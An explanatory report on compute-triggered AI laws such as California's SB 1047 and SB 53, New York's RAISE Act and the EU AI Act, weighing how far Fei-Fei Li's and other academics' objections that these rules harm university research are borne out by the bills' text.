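# Academic and public-interest research objections to compute-triggered AI rules

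## What does a compute-triggered obligation require, and how could it reach research?

A compute-triggered obligation is a legal duty on the developer of an AI model whose training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations. California and the European Union have such laws in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Depending on the law, a developer above the threshold must publish safety information, assess and reduce the model's risks, or report serious incidents to a government office. A developer below the threshold usually has no duties under that law.

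In 2024 Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, and other academics argued that compute-triggered AI rules would harm university research and open science. They mainly opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, all prominent AI researchers, signed letters in favour of the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, but later laws use its threshold and face the same argument about research. That argument depends mostly on how large the thresholds are, and a figure like 10^26 operations is hard to interpret without some idea of what goes into it.

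### Counting training compute

A language model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a program runs through text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), compares the model's prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Each addition or multiplication in this process is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations, regardless of how fast the computer performs them.

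For the most common design of language model there is a shortcut:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from two steps. Passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward, to find out how each parameter should change, takes about four more. (Some models activate only part of their parameters for each token, and for those N is the active part.)

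The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the same formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens: 6 × 3.8×10^9 × 3.3×10^12 ≈ 7.5×10^22 FLOP. About 1,300 training runs of that size would add up to 10^26 FLOP.

A developer can also estimate training compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached in practice. In the Commission's example, a model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, a standard Nvidia processor for AI, at an assumed half of peak speed uses 6.5×10^23 operations. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 56 million chip-hours, or about 6,400 H100s running continuously for a year.

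The thresholds apply to each model separately, so a laboratory that trains hundreds of small models does not have to add their compute together. The Commission's count for its highest threshold covers computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, including the generation of private synthetic training data, even data the developer later discards. It excludes evaluations, failed synthetic-data experiments, and exploratory research that helps only through what people learn from it. Much of a university's computing would be excluded.

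### Why legislators chose compute

Legislators care about what a model can do, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The Commission also judged it unfeasible to list precisely the abilities that make a model general-purpose, so it settled on compute, an "imperfect proxy" that developers can easily calculate.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out the case for these thresholds more fully. Capability has tended to rise with training compute, in regular patterns known as scaling laws. A developer can estimate the amount of compute before training and knows it before release. Outsiders, such as the company that rents out the chips, can potentially check it without seeing trade secrets. Compute also rises with spending, so a threshold directs the rules at the actors with the most resources.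 This last property matters most to the dispute over research, because a threshold that costs tens of millions of dollars to reach should spare universities without the law having to name them.

The same study also describes the weaknesses of compute thresholds. Better algorithms let developers get more capability from less compute. Developers also now improve models with synthetic data and by letting them compute for longer when answering, so the compute used in the first large training run is a weaker guide to the finished model's abilities. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend using thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time, with regular review. Without updates, a threshold gradually stops serving that purpose. As chips get cheaper, reaching it also costs less, so expense does less to keep poorer institutions below it.

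### The thresholds and their legal status

The table gives the main thresholds. The SB 1047 entry follows the version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that both chambers passed. The SB 53 entry follows the enacted text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The New York entry follows the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act.

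| Rule | Trigger | Kind of duty | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | More than 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million | Safety protocol and shutdown capability before training; yearly outside audit; no release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | Never law: Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency report at release; incident reports within 15 days; further duties for companies with large revenues | In force since 1 January 2026 |
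| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | More than 10^26 operations | Much the same as SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, presumed systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations | Notice to the Commission; model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties apply since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
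| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | More than 10^23 operations and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training data | Same dates; the figure is the Commission's indicative criterion and does not bind courts |
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | More than 10^26 operations; more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government on training, security and safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |

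The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that SB 1047's 10^26 figure mirrored the one in President Biden's executive order. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after vetoing SB 1047, going by the dates in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* and DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

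SB 1047's definition of the models it covered changed while the bill was in the legislature. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, an early draft also covered some models on grounds other than the 10^26 compute threshold. Evaluating a 2024 complaint about the bill therefore requires checking which version it addressed.

The final version of SB 1047 required a model to pass both the compute test and the cost test. Its successors, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, require much less of developers but have no cost test, so they can cover cheaper training runs. At an assumed rental price of two dollars per chip-hour, the 56 million chip-hours behind 10^26 operations cost about $112 million, so a model would have met SB 1047's two tests at nearly the same point. At half that price, the run costs $56 million, which would have kept it outside SB 1047, but its developer falls under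 SB 53.

SB 1047 and SB 53 also differ in timing. SB 1047 would have required developers, including any research group planning a very large run, to have the safety protocol in place before training began. SB 53 requires the transparency report only when the developer makes the model available to others. A developer who trains a model above the threshold and keeps it in the laboratory must still report critical safety incidents, but doesn't have to publish a transparency report.

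The two European thresholds are lower. Crossing 10^25 creates a presumption, which the developer can contest by arguing to the Commission that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The duties still apply while the Commission considers the argument. The 10^23 threshold is less firm. It appears only in the Commission's guidelines, and its *General FAQ* states that there may be exceptions on either side of the threshold. Since August 2026 the Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Amendments in July 2026 gave developers more time for other parts of the Act but, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, did not change the duties for general-purpose models.

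All of these numbers can change. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions, considering whether developers can tell early if they are covered and whether outsiders can verify this. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through secondary legislation, and it made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

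### Three routes into research

The claim that a law will harm research can mean different things. A university may have to comply because it trained a large model or modified someone else's. It may also have no legal duty but still lose out because companies respond to the law by sharing less.

A compute-triggered rule reaches research directly when a university or nonprofit laboratory trains a model above the threshold. The legal definitions do not rule this out. SB 1047's definition of "person" included associations and "any other nongovernmental organization", which on its face covers a private university or a charity, and only some of the later laws exempt research. Whether this route matters in practice depends on whether academic and nonprofit groups train models that large, which can be settled by looking at what they have trained so far and what they could afford to train in the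 next few years.

A threshold of 10^23 may reach research that a threshold of 10^26 does not, since the second is a thousand times higher. The Commission lists eight models of roughly one billion parameters, small by current standards, and seven of them are at or above 10^23. Its guidelines also show that the size of research runs influenced the threshold. In the spring of 2025 the Commission consulted the public on a lower figure, supported by examples that included several models below 10^23. Academic groups and research nonprofits had trained those models purely for research, and the Commission concluded that the Act should not cover models of that sort. It dropped them from the examples and raised the threshold. This is decent evidence that regulators did not want to catch such groups, but it does not guarantee that a university's next model will stay below the threshold if it is bigger.

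The modification route starts from models that already exist. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Fine-tuning means training such a model on more data, for example to make it better at medical questions or to study how a safety measure breaks down. It usually takes far less compute than the original training. If a university group fine-tunes a model of 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, the 6ND estimate gives 6 × 7×10^10 × 10^8, or about 4×10^19 operations.

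SB 1047 would have given a fine-tuner a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The group in the example would use about 1/700,000 of that compute.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act set no separate compute threshold for fine-tuning. Their duties fall on a "frontier developer", which they define by how much computing power the person "has used, or intends to use". On the natural reading, a university that adds 10^19 operations to a company's 10^26-operation model is not a frontier developer, even if the modified model is a frontier model. The modified model might qualify because its compute count includes both the original training run and later modifications.

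In the European Union, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the model's original training compute. If the original figure is unknown and the modifier cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other models. The group in the example stays far below both thresholds. However, a project that retrains a model of 7 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens uses about 3.4×10^22 operations, which is just above the lower threshold. That is closer to a second round of full training than to ordinary fine-tuning, and the Commission itself expects few modifications to qualify at present. Those that do mostly bring limited duties, since the documentation covers only the modification, but anyone whose modification of a model with systemic risk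 qualifies also takes on the safety duties. An objection based on this route therefore needs support from the text of the particular law and from figures on how much compute research groups use to modify models.

Compute-triggered rules could also affect researchers indirectly, even those who never approach a threshold, by changing whether the companies that train the largest models release the weights. SB 1047 would have required a developer to plan and test for what other people might do to its model after release, including modifications that could enable a catastrophe. A company that cannot supervise copies on other people's computers might respond by keeping the weights private, leaving researchers with whatever access it chose to sell or grant. European law creates a similar but weaker incentive, since developers of freely licensed open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork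 unless the model counts as a systemic risk.

Supporters of SB 1047 replied in an explainer, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, that a developer could still open-source any covered model after running safety tests and making a reasonable judgement about the results. That is a fair description of what the bill allowed, but it does not settle how many companies would have open-sourced their models, which is what the objection is about.

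The size of academic training runs is decisive for the direct route but has almost no bearing on this one. Even if every university stayed below 10^22 operations, a law could still lead companies to withhold the models that academics study. Showing that this happens requires evidence of what companies released before and after a rule appeared, what reasons they gave, and how much research depended on those releases. This is the hardest of the three claims to test, because companies have commercial reasons to close their models whether or not any law applies.

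## What did Fei-Fei Li argue against SB 1047, and does the bill's text bear her out?

On 6 August 2024, three weeks before the California Assembly passed SB 1047, *Fortune* published Fei-Fei Li's commentary against the bill, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm ...* (Li 2024). Li argued that the bill would do most damage to the public sector, universities and small firms, which were already weaker than the large technology companies. She said it would make a model's original developer liable when other people misused the model. It would also require a "kill switch" that put people off building on open models, she argued, and universities would lose access to models and data. Li also objected that the bill's threshold was arbitrary and would catch universities too if public investment in AI grew, and that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes.

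Li misdescribed which developers the bill covered. Her reading of the kill switch went further than the text clearly supported in August and was wrong by the end of the month. She was right that the original developer stayed responsible for many modified copies of its model, that the bill had no exemption for universities, and that it left out bias and deepfakes. Her most serious charge, that academic research would lose the models it depends on, is a forecast about how companies would behave, so nobody can check it by reading the bill.

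### The text Li was criticising, and the text that passed

According to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), a dated list of the bill's versions, the 3 July text was current when Li wrote. The Legislature amended the bill on 19 August and again on 22 August, then sent the governor the final, "enrolled" version. The table's middle column follows the 3 July text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and the right-hand column follows the enrolled version.

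| Provision | 3 July version | Enrolled version |
|---|---|---|
| Newly trained models covered | More than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | The same |
| Fine-tuned models covered as new models | At least 3×10^25 operations | At least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million |
| What the developer must be able to shut down | Training; "a covered model"; derivatives the developer controls | Training; covered models and derivatives the developer controls |
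| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" that the developer will not produce a model posing unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid producing one |
| Fines for breaking the safety duties | Up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, 30% for repeat violations | The same limits, but only if the violation causes harm or an imminent risk to public safety |
| Yearly outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

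Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) also reported that the August amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, a proposed new regulator, and moved some of its functions to an existing state agency. Most of the changes reduced the burden on developers, but the audit date was moved two years earlier.

### Who the bill covered

Li described the bill as covering any model that used a set amount of computing power "or cost $100 million to train". The July text covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, "the cost of which exceeds" $100 million, so a model had to meet both conditions. The 5 June version also joined them with "and", so Li's "or" did not come from that draft.

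The difference between Li's "or" and the bill's "and" matters greatly to universities because computing gets cheaper. A university that trained a 10^26-operation model for $56 million would have a developer's duties under Li's version of the rule but not under the actual one. As Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* points out, the compute test could take a model out of the bill's scope but could never bring in one that cost less than $100 million to train. The Brookings article *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) explains that legislators added the cost test because falling prices would otherwise have gradually brought smaller companies under the bill. State officials could change the compute threshold from 2027, but only the Legislature could change the cost threshold, apart from a yearly adjustment for inflation.

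The cost test also undermines Li's claim that "budding coders and entrepreneurs" would have to predict every possible use of their models. Under the bill, someone who had not spent $100 million on computing for one model had no safety duties unless they did an enormous amount of fine-tuning on a covered model. Brookings counts Li's claim among the misrepresentations of the bill. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, objected in an open letter to Li that a company able to afford such a training run is hardly "little tech". In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 1047* (2024), had put the threshold at roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model then existing.

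The bill's fine-tuning rules added little burden for small developers and researchers. Reaching the fine-tuning threshold of 3×10^25 operations would cost about $34 million at two dollars per chip-hour, so the $10 million minimum added in August would matter only if the price fell below about 60 cents. The minimum did protect small developers in later years, because officials could lower the compute threshold for fine-tuning starting in 2027 but could not change the dollar figure. Projects below $10 million would therefore "never produce obligations under the bill", according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Because a person who downloads an open model may not know how much fine-tuning others have already done, the same amendments made the bill count only that person's own.

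Li's word "arbitrary" is harder to assess. The Assembly committee supported the bill but thought the figure could be wrong in either direction. It wrote that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause a catastrophe, and that models trained with 10^26 "may end up being completely harmless". Its answer was to let officials update the number. If "arbitrary" means that 10^26 is a round figure that does not mark any known jump in danger, Li was right, and the bill's supporters more or less agreed. But the threshold, though imprecise, did separate the most expensive models from all others in 2024.

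### Liability for what other people do

According to Li, when someone misuses a model, the bill "holds liable the party responsible and the original developer of that model". She is wrong about the party responsible. SB 1047 placed its main duties on developers and on the operators of very large computing clusters, and it contained no penalty for a person who used somebody else's model to do harm. That person would be subject to other laws, which the bill left in place.

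Li was closer to the truth about the original developer, although misuse would not have made a developer liable unless it had also broken one of the bill's duties. The main duties concerned "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; casualties or damage on that scale from a model that committed crimes with little human supervision; and other harms of comparable gravity. Marcus pointed out in his letter that the bill did not require anyone to predict every use, only to take reasonable safeguards against a short list of disasters. The July text also stated that "reasonable assurance" did not mean full or practical certainty.

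For the disasters on that list, however, the bill did hold a developer responsible for versions of its model that others made, which it called "covered model derivatives". These included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with fewer than the 3×10^25 operations needed to make a new covered model. Before release, a developer had to put safeguards on the derivatives as well as on the original. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative could enable a critical harm.

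The Assembly committee doubted that developers could meet this duty. It cited leaked figures that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI guidance suggesting that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens. For a model just above the threshold with as much training text as GPT-4, responsibility would pass to the fine-tuner only after about 4 trillion tokens of further training. Below that, the original developer would remain responsible, even though a stranger could change the model's behaviour with about one twenty-millionth of that amount. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee wrote of guaranteeing safety across such a range. Its only remedy was to let officials revise the fine-tuning threshold from 2027. The committee otherwise called the bill's requirements "not onerous", so its doubt is a concession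 from a friendly source and the best support in the legislative record for Li's complaint about liability. Marcus's letter does not address it.

A developer could not have solved the problem with a licence either. Both versions of the bill voided any contract term that shifted liability under the bill to a user in exchange for access to the developer's products. A company that released its weights could ask downloaders to use the model responsibly, but it could not make them take on its liability.

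The August amendments weakened this part of the bill considerably. The ban on release now applied if there was an unreasonable risk that a model or derivative "will cause or materially enable" a critical harm, rather than "can cause or enable" one, as in the July text. The final version also covered only harms that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model caused or materially enabled. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an explanation of the August text, judges would often ask whether the malicious person could have done the same damage without the developer's contribution.

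The new standard, "reasonable care", comes from negligence law and means the care that a reasonable person would take in a similar situation. Brookings thinks it probably demanded less of developers than "reasonable assurance" and gave them more legal certainty, since courts have applied it for centuries. Li's worry that developers would "act defensively" is somewhat weaker under this standard, because negligence law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care. How much weaker depends on how courts would have treated a released model without the bill, which nobody knew in 2024.

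Brookings slightly overstates the new limits on enforcement. It says the Attorney General could now sue only once a critical harm was imminent or had happened. The enrolled text put a similar condition on fines for breaking the safety duties, but any physical injury or property damage would have met it. The condition did not apply to court orders, so the Attorney General could still have asked a judge to stop a violation before anyone was harmed.

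The final definition of a derivative is also odd. Read literally, the $10 million threshold that legislators added meant a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than that. The original developer would then have had no responsibility for the cheap modifications that worried the committee. This looks like a drafting mistake, and the Section-By-Section Summary treats any modified version as a derivative. A court would have had to decide whether to follow the literal wording or its apparent purpose.

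### The kill switch

Li wrote that the bill "mandates that all models over a certain threshold include a 'kill switch'". She argued that developers would write less code and collaborate less if they feared that the programs they download and build on would be deleted, and that this would "devastate the open-source community".

The bill's term was "full shutdown", and its definition had changed before Li wrote. The 5 June version defined it as stopping a model and all its copies on any computer in the custody or control of the developer or the operator of a computing cluster. It made an exception for some licensed copies, but the wording was very hard to follow. Later in June the Assembly committee rewrote the definition so that a developer could build the shutdown switch into the hardware that trains or runs a model. The committee meant to exclude copies outside the developer's control, and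 told the open-source community to "rest easy".

The new wording was less clear than that. It listed three things that a developer must be able to stop: the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Only the third item mentioned control. An exact copy counted as a derivative, so a copy on a university's server fell most naturally under the third item. On that reading, the developer did not have to be able to shut it down, because the developer did not control it. But a reader could also take "a covered model" to mean the model wherever it was running, including every downloaded copy. For that reason Brookings, which elsewhere criticizes the bill's opponents harshly, calls this claim of Li's "more ambiguous" than a misrepresentation. In August legislators removed the ambiguity by adding "controlled by a developer" to the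 second item as well. Marcus, writing about "the latest version", understood the duty to end once a model had left its developer's control. That is plainly true of the enrolled text and the better reading of the July text.

Even the broad reading does not lead to the result that Li described. Nothing in the July text required developers to build a deletion mechanism into the model's files. Courts could order a developer to delete a model, but the order would cover only derivatives that the developer controlled, and only after harm had occurred or when danger was imminent. If the shutdown duty had extended to copies on other people's computers, a cautious company would probably have kept the weights private. The bill required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown before training began, and no developer can guarantee to switch off a file that anyone may download. Students might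 then never have received the models, rather than having them deleted later.

The duty also applied only before a developer trained a new covered model, and the committee estimated that no existing model came near the threshold. It would not have affected the open-weight models that computer science students were using in August 2024.

A second shutdown duty would have applied to operators of computing clusters, and it could have affected researchers working on someone else's machines. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have needed to be able to shut down the resources that customer used to train or run models. The rule would have applied to a cloud company's largest customers. It would have covered a university running its own cluster only if the cluster could perform 10^20 operations per second, which takes around 100,000 H100 chips at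 the speed assumed in the Commission's example.

### Access to models and data

Li gave most weight to the effect on universities. She wrote that academic research cannot advance "without collaboration and access to model data" and that students learn by studying open-weight models. She concluded that the bill would "cripple" academic research and deal it a "death knell".

Neither version of the bill prohibited a developer from giving researchers a model, its weights or its training data. The same release rules applied to universities as to any other recipient. Li's claim therefore depends on developers responding to the law by keeping weights private, and on older or smaller models being inadequate substitutes in academic research. The bill's text shows how large the legal risk of releasing a model was, but it can't establish either of those conditions.

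The bill's risk to open models was not negligible. Brookings concedes that the bill would make open release harder if a jury found that releasing a dangerous model without restrictions was not reasonable care. It considers that finding possible because determined people can strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. It adds that the bill would make a difference only where negligence law would not have led to the same verdict. A company's lawyers might still treat the bill as a greater risk than negligence law alone, since SB 1047 would have added written protocols, audits and a state official with the power to sue. The effect on research would depend on how companies responded and how much research needs the very largest open models. "Death knell" is far stronger than the provisions justify, though the bill could have caused a smaller loss of access.

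Li also wanted the country to be "doubling down on public-sector AI investment", but she does not mention in her commentary that SB 1047 contained such a plan. The bill proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster whose main purpose, in the July text, was research on the safe use of large models. The August amendments directed the planners to place it within the University of California if possible. The plan's weakness was that the section would take effect only if the Legislature later funded it. Even so, the plan addressed the shortage of computing power that Li names as one of academia's disadvantages.

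### If universities trained larger models

Li granted that academic models "fall beneath this threshold" today, which accepts that the bill would have imposed no developer's duties on any university in 2024. Her most durable argument was that academia "would fall under SB-1047's regulation" if the country shifted investment towards public-sector AI, as she and many of her colleagues wanted.

Li had a point about the bill's text, because neither version exempted research or non-commercial work. Academics were outside the bill only as long as they trained smaller models, although Brookings describes it as "exempting" them.

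A university above both thresholds would have faced the same duties as a large company. Besides the safety protocol, shutdown capability and yearly audits, it would have needed security strong enough for the risks, including attacks by skilled, well-funded groups. It would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and send the state a statement signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. A court deciding whether the university had taken reasonable care could have compared its protocol with those of "developers of comparably powerful models", which in practice means the richest AI companies. For a model with $100 million of training compute, the penalty for a first violation that caused harm could have reached $10 million.

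The August amendments loosened the bill's restrictions on one kind of academic work. The July version required a developer to assess a model's dangers before using it at all, while the enrolled version allowed use for training and "reasonable evaluation" first. A laboratory that had trained a covered model to find its weaknesses could probably have relied on this change. One that wanted to use its model to design medicines would still have had to complete the assessment first. Both would have had to meet the duties that applied before training.

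Whether a university fell under the bill also depended on the definition of a "person", since only a person could be a developer. Private universities such as Stanford fit the definition, but it is less clear whether the University of California and other public universities do. Both versions list individuals, companies, corporations, associations and similar bodies, and end with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". The word "other" implies that everything earlier in the list is also nongovernmental, which would exclude a state university. But the state constitution describes the University of California's governing board as a corporation, and corporations are on the list. A state university's researchers might also count as individuals or as a group acting in concert. Public universities themselves were probably outside the bill, but its authors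 did not say so, and no court ever had to decide.

This complicates Li's prediction. She was writing about public investment, and public universities are the most obvious place to spend it. If they were outside the bill, Berkeley could have used the extra money to train a very large model without becoming a developer, while Stanford would have taken on all of a developer's duties for the same model. A private company that trained a model jointly with a public university would still have counted as a person under the bill.

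Li's "would" is also too strong. Because a model had to meet both tests, cheaper computing alone could not have brought a university under the bill. Someone had to spend more than $100 million on computing for a single model. A large increase in public funding might pay for such a model, or for thousands of smaller projects that never come near the threshold. Which is more likely depends on the size of public computing programmes and how they divide their capacity.

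Li assumes that if a university did train such a model, regulating it would leave the AI ecosystem "worse for it", and her disagreement with the bill's supporters on this point is not about the text. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon could do so whether a company or a professor had trained it, and thieves could steal the weights from either. Someone who believes that risk is real has little reason to exempt universities altogether. Li's best reply would be that a safety staff and yearly audits are a small expense for a company with billions in revenue but a heavy one for a research group, so the same rules would discourage the group much more. That argument supports lighter duties or public help with compliance, but it does not show that a very large academic model needs no safety protocol.

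### What the bill left out

Li was right that SB 1047 did not deal with bias or deepfakes. The critical harms it lists start at mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and the July text mentions deepfakes only in its summary of existing law.

This is a fair description of the bill's scope but a weak reason to reject it, since a legislature can deal with different problems in different laws. California did so in September 2024, when, according to Brookings, Newsom signed several bills on the use of AI in elections and the entertainment industry. Marcus wrote that Li said she favoured AI legislation but offered no concrete proposal of her own for mass casualties, large cyberattacks or the other disasters the bill was about. Her commentary does invite the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, to work with her on a different law, but the principles it lists for that law are support for open-source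 development, uniform and well-reasoned rules, and consumer confidence, none of which is a measure against catastrophic misuse.

### How members of Congress used her argument

Li's argument reached national politics within ten days. On 15 August, eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Zoe Lofgren, wrote to Governor Newsom opposing the bill, partly because of its effect on open-source AI. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, issued a statement the next day. She cited Li as one of the world's leading thinkers on AI and called the bill well-intentioned but ill informed. She also repeated Li's contrast between the weak and the strong, saying legislation should help small entrepreneurs and academia lead, rather than big technology companies.

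In this form, the argument lost Li's acknowledgement that academic models were below the threshold. Listeners who heard a politician warn that the bill was bad for academia had no reason to suspect that its direct duties applied to no university at the time. Pelosi also made her statement three days before the first of the amended August texts.

The Legislature passed the amended bill despite Li's objections. The Assembly approved it 49 to 15, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The Senate then approved it 29 to 9, according to the follow-up release, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

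## What did researchers who signed letters against and for SB 1047 say?

Li was one of many academics who publicly supported or opposed SB 1047 in the summer of 2024. In the week of her commentary, researchers at the University of California published a statement against the bill, and three organisations that build or host open models sent Senator Wiener their objections. The same week, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders in support. After the August amendments, 81 academics asked Governor Newsom to sign the bill, and in September three Berkeley computer scientists headed a letter asking him to veto it.

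Both sides thought open models were useful for research. They disagreed about which models companies would hold back, how likely a catastrophe was, and how much research it was worth giving up to make one less likely.

### The letters against the bill

The University of California statement was signed by faculty, postdocs and graduate students on seven campuses: Berkeley, Davis, Los Angeles, Riverside, San Diego, Santa Barbara and Santa Cruz. Postdocs and graduate students at Stanford and the University of Southern California also signed, according to the California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that opposed the bill. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported that researchers from over 20 other institutions joined them.

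The signatories called their perspective "researcher-centric". They expected the bill to discourage companies from releasing open models, which would hurt research. They considered forecasts of AI risk and assessments of a model's "capability" unscientific. They also thought the bill's "near-term carve outs for open-weight models" were insufficient. CalChamber reported these themes without the reasoning behind them, so the meaning of the last one is unclear. It may refer to the July text's limits on the shutdown duty and on responsibility for heavily fine-tuned copies. "Near-term" suggests the signatories worried that such protections would run out, perhaps because a threshold above every existing model protects open models only until developers train bigger ones.

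*California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, mentions dozens of academics who argued that the bill would interfere with their academic freedom, probably a reference to the same statement. No university had a covered model, so any interference would have come through companies' decisions about what to share.

The most detailed objections came on 8 August from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser; EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group; and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) praised the CalCompute plan and said they supported the bill's goals, but asked Wiener for several changes:

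- Define "reasonable assurance" more precisely, in consultation with open-source, academic and business groups.
- Reconsider the duty to identify tests that would show a model won't enable a critical harm, especially for versions that other people have modified.
- Require the proposed Frontier Model Division to update the definition of a covered model regularly, because startups, researchers and academic institutions would probably pass the compute threshold within a short time.
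- Broaden the definition of an open-source model to include models that developers release openly but with some legal or technical restrictions.

They explained the second request by comparing a model to a word processor, whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison is a poor match for the bill, because a ransom note is not a critical harm and a word processor contributes very little to something a criminal can write by hand. But the complaint about modified versions was reasonable, and the Assembly committee had expressed much the same doubt.

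The August amendments met some of these requests. They changed the safety standard and created a Board of Frontier Models, which Brookings describes as a body of experts to update the thresholds and issue technical guidance. They kept the duty to put safeguards on modified versions. As the bill went to the governor, Mozilla still asked him, in its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), to consider "the serious harm this bill may do to the open source ecosystem".

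Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, had already told the journalist Sharon Goldman that the bill's aim of making developers more accountable was in line with Hugging Face's earlier positions. But he thought its drafters had misunderstood who the developers were (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). Public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers also train models, and Jernite said these models play an "indispensable role" in scientific understanding and informed regulation.

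According to SB 1047's statement of purpose, AI innovation should be accessible to academic researchers and startups as well as large companies. In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the AI Alliance, a coalition of organisations that develop or use AI, argued that the bill would defeat this purpose because its technically infeasible requirements would reduce access to the most advanced work.

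In the much shorter September letter, *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, Stoica, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) wrote that the bill would stifle open-source development, investment and small businesses, and that it was not grounded in evidence. The first three signatories listed are Berkeley professors Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia. Of the 228 listed signatories, 21 (about 9%) gave a university affiliation. The signatories praised California's academic research but made no argument about how the bill would affect it.

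Some signatories made that argument in personal messages to the governor. Gonzalez wrote that the bill would "kill" the open-source development of models, which he called "essential for AI research including work on AI safety". Surya Ganguli, an associate professor at Stanford, asked Newsom to regulate uses of AI instead of making people afraid to release open models. Siddhartha Jain, a research scientist at the chip company Nvidia, wrote that open-source developers rely on models that large organisations have already trained, and that the bill would make it too risky for those organisations to release the weights.

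William Wang, who holds a chair in AI at UC Santa Barbara, wrote in the same collection of messages that the bill would harm AI education and research on University of California campuses "by diverting resources away from core academic programs". He did not explain how. A university that had not trained a covered model would have had almost nothing to comply with. CalCompute might have competed with those programs for money, but only once the Legislature had funded it. Wang's claim would make more sense if the university later trained covered models and had to pay for its own audits and safety staff.

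### The letters for the bill

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called SB 1047 the "bare minimum for effective regulation" in the first supporting letter, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, dated 7 August. Under the bill, developers would assess the risks themselves and would not need a licence or a government agency's permission to train or release a model. They would also not be strictly liable, meaning liable for a catastrophe regardless of how careful they had been. The four professors complained that dangerous AI systems faced fewer regulations than "sandwich shops or hairdressers". They also endorsed the bill's protections for employees who report safety problems.

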